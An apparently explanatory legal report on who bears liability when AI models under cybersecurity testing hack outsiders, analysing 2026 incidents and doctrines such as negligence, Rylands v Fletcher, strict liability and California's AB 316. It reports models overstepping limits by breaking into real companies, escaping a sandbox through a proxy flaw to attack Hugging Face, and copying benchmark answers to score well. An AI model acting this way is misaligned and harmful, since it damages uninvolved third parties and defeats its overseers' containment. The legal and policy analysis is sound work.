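# Who is liable when an AI system under test harms outsiders

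## Test systems, the parties who run them, and the basic law of liability

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, and some tests measure how well a model can break into computers. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked outside organisations during such tests. Liability law determines who must pay for this harm. The loss could fall on the developer (or lab) that built the model, the outside tester that evaluated it, the infrastructure operators that supplied software, cloud computing or hosting, or the hacked organisation, if it cannot recover from anyone else. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on such a case. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, as Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

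In one incident, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 was given a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a security-testing company with offices in Israel and the US, had built the network and invented a company for the model to attack. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the connection was live and the invented company shared its name with a real website's domain. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The real company had no part in the exercise. Who, if anyone, owes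 it money depends on what each party controlled and which rules a court applies.

### Why developers test hacking with the safeguards off

A test system is an AI model, with its tools and surroundings, that someone is training or evaluating rather than using to serve customers. It runs in a test environment, or sandbox, made up of computers and a network meant to keep it away from outside systems.

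Developers test a model's hacking ability to decide how much protection it needs before public release. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how firms first map the ways a model could help an attacker, then build evaluations for those abilities, and then add safeguards where needed. Anthropic began in February 2025 with 40 capture-the-flag challenges and has since added benchmarks that require a model to find new vulnerabilities in software.

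A released model usually has two kinds of protection against misuse. It is trained to refuse harmful requests, and separate programs called classifiers scan its inputs and outputs and block forbidden hacking work. A test with both in place would measure the protection along with the model's ability, so developers remove some of the protection, though how much varies. For Irregular's tests, Anthropic switched off the classifiers and the usual misuse monitoring but kept the model's safety training. For the in-house test that ended in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, OpenAI also reduced the models' refusals (OpenAI, 2026).

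Without those protections, the safety of outsiders depends almost entirely on the test environment. Anthropic wrote that testing without the release safeguards is safe only if the evaluation is "appropriately contained", and that those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. The second claim could matter a good deal in court, but it comes from the company itself. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that nobody outside the company could evaluate that claim while Anthropic withheld the logs.

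Developers bring in outside testers for variety and independence. Anthropic says its partners offer more diverse environments than it could build alone. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives another reason, which is to keep the company from confirming its own beliefs. It also says that OpenAI offers all such testers compensation that never depends on the result, though some decline it. The work is fast and repetitive. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, typically within 48 to 72 hours.

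### Who controls what

Control matters because a court will ask what each party could have done to prevent the harm. The table compares the tests Irregular ran for Anthropic, the test OpenAI ran in-house, and a test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran in July 2026 and described in its *Incident Report* (2026).

| | Irregular's tests for Anthropic | OpenAI's in-house test | AISI's test |
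|---|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI built the models; AISI switched off the classifiers |
| Instructions | Anthropic's prompt, Irregular's scenario | OpenAI | AISI |
| Network | Irregular's environment; the two companies misunderstood each other about internet access | OpenAI | AISI |
| Monitoring | Both companies could review records | OpenAI | AISI |
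| Software and hosting | Neither company names its suppliers; one model also used PyPI, a public registry of Python software | Another company's package software, which OpenAI hosted itself | AISI's own research environment; models also used GitHub, a code-hosting platform |

The difficult case is the one involving two companies. Irregular says that the instructions gave the model the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network, and that nobody told it to attack the real domain. In a later assessment, Anthropic says that none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. Both accounts can be true, since naming one target does not put others off limits, but they leave open whose job it was to define the scope.

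Responsibility for monitoring is just as unclear. Anthropic wrote that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Casar asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". Anthropic also wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That statement describes engineering culture, and the words "as if" make it unlikely to count as a legal admission.

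Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is more damaging to the company because it concedes that Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to sealing the sandbox by default, verifying the seal before each evaluation, stating the scope in every prompt and monitoring runs as they happen. These commitments assign responsibilities for future tests, but they are less useful to a plaintiff suing over earlier ones, because Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars using a defendant's later precautions to prove earlier negligence. A plaintiff may still use them for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it.

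### A missing barrier, a defeated barrier and an open door

News coverage tends to call all of these events escapes, but the word fits only some of them.

In a misconfigured test, someone has set up the environment wrongly, so the model can reach outside systems without breaking through any barrier. Irregular's tests are the example, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Meta also got onto the internet and compromised outsiders during them. A victim's lawyer would point to a check that nobody made, and the parties would then dispute who should have made it.

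An escape occurs when a test system defeats a barrier and gets out of an environment that was meant to be closed. OpenAI's models could use the network only to install software packages through an intermediary program. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that program and worked their way to a machine with internet access. In such a case the developer did build a barrier, so the argument is about whether a careful developer would have expected its model to get through and would have added another safeguard behind it.

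AISI's test had no such barrier, because the institute had deliberately granted internet access so that the models could work as a capable human attacker would. Some of the models targeted real people and organisations. A claimant would therefore have to challenge the decision to grant access. AISI's own account offers some support for that challenge, because the institute reported that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved.

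Robinson (2026), writing for legal and security professionals, warns against treating the summer's disclosures as repeats of the same escape. His survey also includes a case that is hard to classify. Frontier Security, a US testing firm, found that Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, had copied a benchmark's answers from GitHub. The sandbox blocked most of the web but left GitHub reachable so that software packages could be maintained. The access was therefore deliberate but mistakenly broad. AISI's test was also hard to classify. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the model to treat the task as impossible within its proper scope, which may have pushed it towards the open internet.

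### Civil claims, crimes and regulatory enforcement

A single hack can lead to several kinds of legal proceeding. In a civil claim, the victim sues, usually for compensation. For example, a company might sue a developer for the cost of rebuilding its servers, and would normally have to show that its case is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. For most serious offences, it also has to prove a guilty state of mind. Someone who deliberately breaks into a bank's computers may go to prison.

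In regulatory enforcement, a public authority acts to make a company obey the law, which does not necessarily compensate the victim. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other alleged incidents. He wants the company to change its practices and give up profits that he attributes to unlawful conduct, according to NetNewsLedger's *California sues OpenAI over safeguards after AI agent hacked Hugging Face* (2026). He has not proved his allegations. Bonta filed in an ordinary civil court, so his case differs from a victim's in who is suing and what they seek.

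Legislators may add to the list. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by several US senators to hold both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable when someone misuses the models.

### Why the victim cannot rely on a contract

A contract ordinarily gives rights only to the parties who made it, a limit called privity. Anthropic and Irregular had dealings with each other, but the company whose database Claude opened had no agreement with either of them about the test. Robinson notes that public reporting does not disclose how the contracts divide responsibility, and the excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 concern confidentiality and publication. If a tester had promised to cover all of a lab's losses (an indemnity), the promise would determine which of them finally bore those losses. It would not remove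 the victim's claim against either of them, and would not ordinarily create one.

The victim therefore has to rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs, which applies even between strangers, or on a statute that lets victims sue. American courts once used privity to protect manufacturers from negligence claims by people who had not bought from them directly. New York's highest court rejected that approach in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). Buick had fitted another manufacturer's wheel without properly inspecting it, the wheel collapsed, and the court held Buick liable to a driver who had bought the car from a dealer. A lab that fails to check its tester's network is in a somewhat similar position. But MacPherson suffered bodily injury, whereas a hacked company mostly loses data, working time and money, which courts protect less readily.

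### Negligence, vicarious liability and strict liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care. A claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty means that the defendant owed care to this claimant, as a driver does to other people on the road. Courts look largely, though not only, at whether the defendant's conduct created a foreseeable risk to people in the claimant's position. A lab that instructs a model to attack computers can hardly argue that it could not foresee the model attacking the wrong one. A model is not a legal person and nobody can sue it, so its apparent beliefs matter mainly as evidence of what the people in charge should have expected. In July Anthropic attributed its incidents mostly to operational failure and to the model's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation.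 The company's later assessment withdrew the stronger claims about belief and identified biased reasoning and recklessness. It is harder for Anthropic to argue that these tendencies were a surprise, because it had already described milder forms of them in documents about earlier models.

Breach means falling short of reasonable care, as a driver does who looks at a phone instead of the road. Judge Learned Hand put the idea as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. A party is careless if

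B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Courts rarely calculate with it, but it does show how an argument over a misconfigured test would go. Checking a network connection is cheap. The probability looks tiny at first, since Anthropic initially found six harmful runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. But developers run these evaluations many thousands of times, and the fair comparison is between one check of the environment and the risk of the whole series.

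Experts disagree about how far existing practice determines what counts as due care. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during testing is a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, said someone could follow every best practice and still probably need new ones. Mittelsteadt's remark applies to a connection left open by mistake, while a developer whose model got past a real barrier would find more support in Fredrikson's. Robinson considers measures such as network restrictions and continuous monitoring to be recognised risk management, but not yet a settled legal standard for AI evaluations.

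Causation requires first that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and second that it was close enough in kind to the risk that made the conduct careless. If a driver with bad brakes hits a cyclist whom good brakes would not have saved, the bad brakes did not cause the injury. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. That nearly concedes the first requirement as a matter of fact, but leaves open who was at fault for the connection. A harm can also have several causes, and the victim's own weak passwords may be one of them.

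Damage means actual loss of a kind that the law compensates. A near miss on the motorway, for example, does not give anyone a claim in negligence. During AISI's test, an OpenAI model exposed a server carrying attack code to the public internet, but OpenAI (2026) reported that the set-up did not work and that there was no evidence of any real system contacting it. That exposure alone would probably not support a negligence claim, however careless the test may have been. Under the economic loss rule, courts also often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss where the claimant has suffered no injury or property damage.

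An injured outsider may be able to prove that the operator of an opaque system was at fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that a court can reasonably infer fault when an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, without examining the underlying data. The same inference applies fairly well to a test that someone left connected to the internet. It is weaker when a system escapes through an unknown flaw, because that could happen to a careful developer.

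Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong. If a delivery company's employee carelessly runs someone over while making deliveries, the company pays, even if it chose and trained him well. The rule does not ordinarily extend to independent contractors, and Irregular is a separate company. There are exceptions, including one for especially dangerous work. A lab also remains liable for its own carelessness, such as giving a tester a model without its usual safeguards and never checking the tester's environment.

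Strict liability does not require proof of breach. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable if it mauls a neighbour, however good the cage was, though the neighbour still has to prove that the tiger caused the injury. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that he does not expect judges to apply this rule to AI makers under current law, at least where they regard the technology as useful to society. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. The choice of rule may matter little when a test was misconfigured, because the carelessness is fairly easy to describe. It could decide a case in which the system escaped, because a developer that took every reasonable precaution would be liable only under strict liability.

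## Liability without fault: from escaped reservoirs to proposals for AI, 1868 to early 2026

The rule that makes a tiger's keeper pay has a relative in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English case about a burst reservoir.

### Rylands v Fletcher and its narrowing

John Rylands hired an engineer and contractors to build a reservoir for his mill in Lancashire. They came across disused mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them. When water filled the reservoir, it burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine nearby. Rylands had not been careless himself and knew nothing of the shafts, but the House of Lords held him liable. It approved the rule Justice Blackburn had stated in the lower court, that a person who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cairns added that the rule applied only if the use of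 the land was "non-natural".

An AI system that escapes during testing can be compared to a burst reservoir, since its developer also collects something dangerous and undertakes to keep it in. *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs*, published on the UK Human Rights Blog in August 2026, made this comparison and raised agency and vicarious liability as other possible grounds for liability.

English courts have narrowed the rule considerably since 1868. In *Read v J Lyons & Co* (1947), a shell exploded inside a munitions factory and injured an inspector, who lost because nothing had escaped from the premises. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent had seeped from a tannery into a water company's borehole, and the House of Lords held that a defendant is liable only for kinds of damage it could have foreseen. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the Lords kept the rule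 but limited it to exceptionally dangerous things and extraordinary uses of land, and required the claimant to have an interest in the land affected. The Court of Appeal went further in *Gore v Stannard* (2012), where a fire had spread from a tyre store. It held that the rule did not apply because the dangerous thing itself must escape, and the tyres had stayed on the premises.

A hacked company's claim would probably fail on more than one of these points. The developer could easily foresee an intrusion. But a model that breaks into a distant server sends commands over a network while the model stays where it is, as the tyres did, and the victim loses data and staff time rather than the use of land. An English court could still extend the rule, though judges in recent cases have shown little willingness to do so.

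### The American test for abnormally dangerous activities

In the United States the idea grew into a general doctrine. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and academics, summarises the common law in its Restatements, which bind nobody until a court adopts them. Under section 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1977), anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is liable for resulting harm to people, land or movable property, even after taking the utmost care. The harm has to be of the kind that makes the activity dangerous in the first place. Section 520 gives six factors for deciding which activities qualify:

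- a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or movable property
- the likelihood that the harm will be great
- the inability to eliminate the risk with reasonable care
- the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage
- its inappropriateness to the place where it happens
- the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community

A judge weighs the six factors together. A claimant need not establish all of them, though one alone is rarely enough. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* argues that the doctrine may offer victims of the 2026 incidents the simplest path to redress, but it overstates the claimant's burden by calling the factors "elements of proof".

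Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) (2010) has a shorter test. It treats an activity as abnormally dangerous if the activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when all actors take reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Place and community value are no longer separate factors, so a developer loses some useful arguments. But "all actors" includes potential victims. Mondaq reports that Claude got into real systems through weak passwords and endpoints that required no authentication, so a developer could argue that careful victims would have faced much less danger.

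### The factors applied to a hacking test

No court has applied either version to an AI evaluation, so how they would apply is a matter of inference. Much depends on how a judge describes the activity. *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) arose from a leak of a toxic, flammable chemical at a rail yard near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the manufacturer strictly liable, and wrote that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not substances. By that reasoning, a claimant cannot win just by showing how well a model hacks, but has to show that testing such a model with its safeguards off is abnormally dangerous.

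The degree of risk varies with the environment. Anthropic first counted about one harmful run in 23,500. In AISI's test, where the institute had deliberately opened internet access, ten of 122 runs (about one in twelve) contained unsanctioned actions, according to Mondaq. A judge who treats open-internet testing as a separate activity would see a high risk, while one who considers hacking evaluations in general would see a low risk per run, repeated many times.

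The likely scale of the harm is also debatable. Hugging Face reported unauthorized access to limited internal datasets and service credentials, and faced a potentially costly clean-up. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and the best-known advocate of strict liability for AI, accepts that this was compensable harm, but adds in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* (2026) that the same escape could have hit critical infrastructure. His hypothetical is relevant because courts applying the doctrine consider the danger inherent in an activity as well as the loss in the case at hand. A judge would still want evidence that tests can cause damage on that scale.

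I'd expect most cases to turn on whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk.

In *Indiana Harbor*, careful handling could have prevented the leak, so Posner saw no need to go beyond negligence. The same holds for a misconfigured test, where someone could have checked the connection. The OpenAI escape is a harder case. Weil argues that substantial danger remained despite a model specification that forbade such conduct, training meant to make the models follow it, and an isolated environment with tightly constrained network access. OpenAI could answer that a machine with no route to the internet would have contained the models. But a defendant who says that ordinary care would have prevented the escape partly concedes that it did not take such care. Claimants who argue that ordinary care could not have prevented the escape strengthen their case for strict liability but weaken their case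 for negligence, although American procedure lets them plead the two in the alternative.

The common-usage factor favours the claimant because, although security professionals attack their clients' networks with permission every day, few organisations run advanced models with the safeguards off against practice networks. This factor depends on how many people carry on the activity, not on the number of runs.

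The factor about place is easier to apply to blasting in a town than to computing. A hacking test presumably belongs on a sealed network rather than a connected one, so this factor leads back to how carefully someone sealed the network. The community-value factor favors the developer, because the tests show which protections a model needs before release.

A claimant who wins on the factors may still lose because of the kind of harm suffered. The Third Restatement limits this form of strict liability to physical harm, meaning bodily injury or damage to tangible property, so copying database rows does not qualify. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a case about interference with movable property, the California Supreme Court similarly rejected a claim over unwanted emails that had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their operation. A company that had to replace its servers would have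 a better argument than one whose files an intruder merely read. The physical-harm requirement would be met if a test system disabled hospital equipment and injured a patient.

### Weil's proposal and its rivals

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which first circulated in 2024, before the incidents, starts from the observation that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. A company that could never pay for the worst outcome has too little reason to prevent it. A more ordinary problem is that victims may be unable to prove carelessness.

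*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes strict liability as an answer to the problem of proof. It suggests that courts could treat training and deploying AI systems with "unpredictable and uncontrollable properties" as abnormally dangerous activities, or that state legislatures could tell them to. It concedes that this would extend existing law significantly, but describes the change as consistent with the reasons for having that category.

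For catastrophes he proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. They would make a developer pay, after a small accident, for the large one that it risked. In simplified form:

D = (q × L) / p

Here q is the chance per test of a catastrophe nobody could pay for, L is the loss it would cause, p is the chance per test of a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit, and D is the extra sum due after each smaller accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that q is one in a billion, L is $1 trillion and p is one in 10,000. Each test then has an expected loss of $1,000 that victims could not recover, and the developer would have to pay an extra $10 million after each smaller accident to make up for it.

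Existing law makes such awards difficult. Punitive damages normally require malice, recklessness or something similar, so they are hard to impose on a careful defendant. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court also said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. If the victim in the example had lost $200,000, the multiple would be 50. The formula also requires an estimate of q, and nobody has a reliable one. Weil concedes that the risk in the Hugging Face case may have been small, since all the evidence suggests the models were only trying to get the benchmark answers. His framework also includes compulsory insurance, with requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk he was to give that February.

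Other proposals accept strict liability but divide it differently. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would class the creation and operation of highly general, capable and autonomous AI as abnormally dangerous, with joint and several liability. A victim could collect the whole loss from any party the rule covers, which might include an outside tester as well as the lab. Systems with negligible expected harm would be exempt. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) would follow the nuclear power model and make the developer alone liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences". Testers and hosting companies would owe the victim nothing, which would keep litigation and premiums down. But the possible criteria for a critical occurrence include a monetary threshold, and the known 2026 intrusions might well fall below it. Anat Lior takes a position between the two in Axios, arguing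 that labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility but that companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

### Objections and replies

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan, an associate professor at Yale Law School, makes the most detailed case against strict liability. He points out that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and he would keep it as the foundation. One of his reasons is that developers who have to pay for every harm their models cause, but receive only part of the benefit, may hold back useful technology. He imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns to hack and robs a crypto wallet. He thinks hardly any court would make the developer pay merely for having released that model.

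That example concerns misuse by a customer, and it is much less persuasive when a developer itself switches off the safeguards and directs a model to hack. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that any liability regime for frontier AI would probably amount to strict liability in practice, and compares AI to platform technologies whose providers have wide protection from claims over misuse. The same objection applies, because only the lab and its tester were using the model in these incidents.

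However, safety tests benefit the public as well as the company, so a developer that bears the full cost of every accident might run too few of them. Weil answers that strict liability leads a developer to look for the cheapest place to cut risk. This works only if the rule also covers released models. Otherwise, a developer could reduce its liability by testing less and leaving customers to discover the problems.

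Ramakrishnan also worries that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating dangers and disclosing them. The worry about investigation seems to apply more to negligence than to strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that finds reckless tendencies in its model creates evidence that it could have foreseen an accident. Under strict liability, that evidence matters little because the developer would have to pay anyway. But a company facing automatic liability would have a stronger motive not to tell the people it harmed, who may not otherwise find out. According to Mondaq, two of the three organisations that Claude breached learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them.

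This reflects an older disagreement about how much tort law can do. In 2024, Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung described it as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability addresses the core problem directly. Ramakrishnan's later article still concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need to check developers' safety work in advance.

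He suggests that courts adopt a rule between negligence and strict liability. When a model does something closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, he would let the victim reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A more aggressive version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. He would also widen the duty of care to cover purely economic loss caused by such behaviour. Breaking into a stranger's database fits his description well. His proposal might help a company that has lost only data and working time more than the abnormally dangerous activity rule would, because that rule would still require physical harm.

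### Product liability for a model that nobody has received

Product liability also allows compensation without proof of carelessness. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court held a manufacturer strictly liable for an injury caused by a defective product it had placed on the market. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the same court let bystanders sue, so a hacked company would not have to be a customer to sue.

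The requirement that the manufacturer place the article on the market makes product liability hard to apply to a system under test. OpenAI ran the Hugging Face test itself, with one model still unreleased and the safeguards reduced, and nothing public suggests that it had supplied that configuration to anyone. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has said that law enforcers can already act against companies for "creating and releasing dangerous, unvetted, or defective products", as The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* reports. But a company testing a system may have created such a product without releasing it. The same behaviour could therefore become subject to product liability only once the model is launched.

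A claimant has a slightly stronger argument when an outside firm runs the test, because the model leaves the developer's sole control. American product liability law also covers some commercial supply other than sales, such as leasing, and a claimant could argue that it should cover access for testing too. But a lab that pays a firm to examine its model is buying a service from that firm. Ramakrishnan lists private access and internal deployment among the situations that product liability does not adequately cover.

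Even if supply were established, the claimant would have to show that a model is a product. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot's design to proceed. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) think the ruling may have limited application to agents without a chatbot's human-like features. In the European Union, a directive treats software as a product.

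### The AI system as employee or agent

If a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, the company would have been liable even if it had not been careless itself. Weil uses this comparison to show the gap in the law. In his example of the limits of an employer's liability, a nightclub must pay if its bouncer breaks a patron's arm by handling him too roughly at the door, but not if the bouncer leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. OpenAI's models were pursuing the goal the company had set, a high benchmark score, so by analogy they were still doing their job.

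The analogy fails under present law because vicarious liability requires a wrong by someone else, and a model has no legal duties to breach. Agency law does not help either because, as Mukherjee and Chang explain, a legal agent must be a person who consents to act for someone else and owes them duties of loyalty. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that courts are probably not ready to find intent in anything that is not human (*When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, The Straits Times). California's AB 316 stops defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defense, but it does not make the AI an employee.

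If courts treated the model as an employee, they would also have to decide whose employee it was. When one firm lends a worker to another, courts generally ask which firm controlled the work at the time. The two companies shared control in Irregular's tests, so the answer would be unclear.

A legislature could avoid the personhood problem by attributing the model's acts directly to a company. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum proposal from July 2026, would treat whoever deploys a model as if it had done what the model did. Where the law requires intent, a court would look for it in the AI. Under this rule, OpenAI itself would count as having hacked Hugging Face. The proposal is less clear when an outside firm runs the test, since both the lab and the tester could be said to deploy the model. Weil describes bills in Rhode Island and New York that are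 more precise about who pays. If a model does something that would be a tort for a human, and neither the user nor any intermediary intended it or was negligent, the developer pays no matter how careful it was.

### Two frameworks from 2026

Two academic papers try to make more progress using existing doctrines. Neither covers models under test, so the results for such models have to be inferred.

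Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, sorts cases by how the harmful step relates to the human's plan. He would have a court read the interaction log to determine whether a human set an overall objective, whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connects that objective to the harmful step, whether the step was within the system's declared scope and permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary, for instance by affecting outsiders, without confirmation. If the system pursued a new objective of its own, Yao calls this autonomous drift and would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective product. If the system chose an unauthorised means to an authorised end, he compares it to an independent contractor and asks who controlled the means.

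In both main types of 2026 incident, the models appear to have pursued an assigned goal by unauthorised means. Claude was trying to retrieve hidden information, as Anthropic had instructed, and OpenAI's models were trying to score well. Yao's strict product liability would therefore not apply, and responsibility would fall on whoever gave the system its tools and failed to constrain them. In OpenAI's in-house test, that is OpenAI. In the Irregular tests, it could be both companies, since one configured the model and the other the network. Weil also starts from the assigned goal, but uses an analogy with employees to reach liability without fault, whereas Yao would still examine design and control.

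Yao's proposed rules on records may help a victim more than his categories. He would require developers or deployers to keep tamper-evident logs of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. If logs were missing or selective, a court could infer a defect or shift the burden of proof to the party that controlled the logging. Under such a rule, the answer to Casar's question about who collected and reviewed the network logs would affect the outcome of a lawsuit.

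Mukherjee and Chang propose a way of organising evidence rather than a new ground of liability. They would assess the people behind an AI system by its features: the goal it was built to pursue as evidence of intent, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of what was foreseeable, and its safety architecture as evidence of care. A court would then draw a graph of the companies, people and AI systems involved and weight each link between them as heavy, moderate or light.

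For the Irregular tests, the link from Anthropic to Claude would show a goal of hacking an invented company, which is poor evidence of intent to harm a real one. Any warnings in the model's own records could show that the danger was foreseeable. Anthropic's reliance on a single layer of defence and Irregular's link to the network it had built would both weigh heavily on the question of care. For the OpenAI test, nearly all the weight would fall on one company, but the barrier that the models defeated would count in its favour. The method helps a court compare the parties' contributions, but it does not establish how many layers of containment reasonable care required, and the weights would still depend on expert evidence and argument.

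Mukherjee and Chang also discuss the Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber settled with members of the victim's family within weeks, so the case produced no civil ruling on what a company owes strangers harmed by its test system.

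## Statutes written before the incidents, 2024 to January 2026

With few rulings to rely on, a hacked company would also look for a statute. California and the European Union had passed laws on AI harm before the 2026 incidents, but legislators mostly had products and their customers in mind. It is often unclear whether these laws cover a model that a company is only testing.

### AB 316 and the argument that the AI acted alone

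California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

The argument that AB 316 deals with has rarely come up, and the Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with it (*AB 316*, 2025). The committee's example was Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have rejected the argument even without AB 316.

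AB 316 does not require the developer to have released the model. Legislators knew how to include such a requirement, because an existing California law on training data covers only generative AI that a developer has released and made publicly available, according to the preamble of the California Legislature's *AB 316*. The legislative record also suggests that AB 316 covers tests. In its *AB 316* analysis (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection illustrated loss of control with an episode from OpenAI's testing of GPT-4, in which the model got a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website. So AB 316 very probably applies to the 2026 tests, at least where California law governs the claim.

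Under subdivision (c), a defendant can still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation or foreseeability, and present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Legislators added this language on 2 September 2025, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that courts might otherwise exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved.

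If the company whose database Claude opened sued Anthropic in California, Anthropic could not defend itself by arguing that Claude picked the target by itself. It could still argue that Irregular was at fault for the open connection, that the plaintiff's own poor security let Claude in, or that a careful developer would not have expected Claude to attack a real business. But it could not ask a jury to assign part of the fault to Claude, because a model is presumably neither a person nor an entity.

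The ban and the exceptions are hardest to separate on foreseeability. An earlier committee analysis said that defendants might argue their AI "acted unforeseeably" and that the bill sought to foreclose this argument, yet the September amendment expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. One way to reconcile the two is to distinguish causation from reasonable care. In ordinary tort law, the independent act of a third person can sometimes break the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. On this reading, AB 316 stops a developer from treating its model as that third person but lets it use the same facts to show that it took reasonable care. OpenAI, for example, could present evidence that its models exploited a previously unknown flaw, but it would then have to explain why a careful company would have had no second barrier.

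### Why AB 316 does not create a claim

An affirmative defence lets a defendant escape liability even if the plaintiff proves every part of the claim. Removing one therefore helps only a plaintiff who already has a claim. The hacked company would still have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, and the economic loss rule could defeat its claim.

TechNet warned that the bill risked imposing strict liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that it "does not alter the basis for liability", and the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. One supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, agreed that the bill would not make any plaintiff's case easier to prove, and regretted this because it wanted California to go further. Given this record, a court would have little reason to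 read a new form of liability into the statute.

### Does an outside tester "use" the model?

AB 316 does not define "used", but in the ordinary sense Irregular used Claude when it ran the model in its own environment as part of a commercial service. A tester that removes safeguards may also have "modified" the AI, as AISI arguably did when it switched off classifiers.

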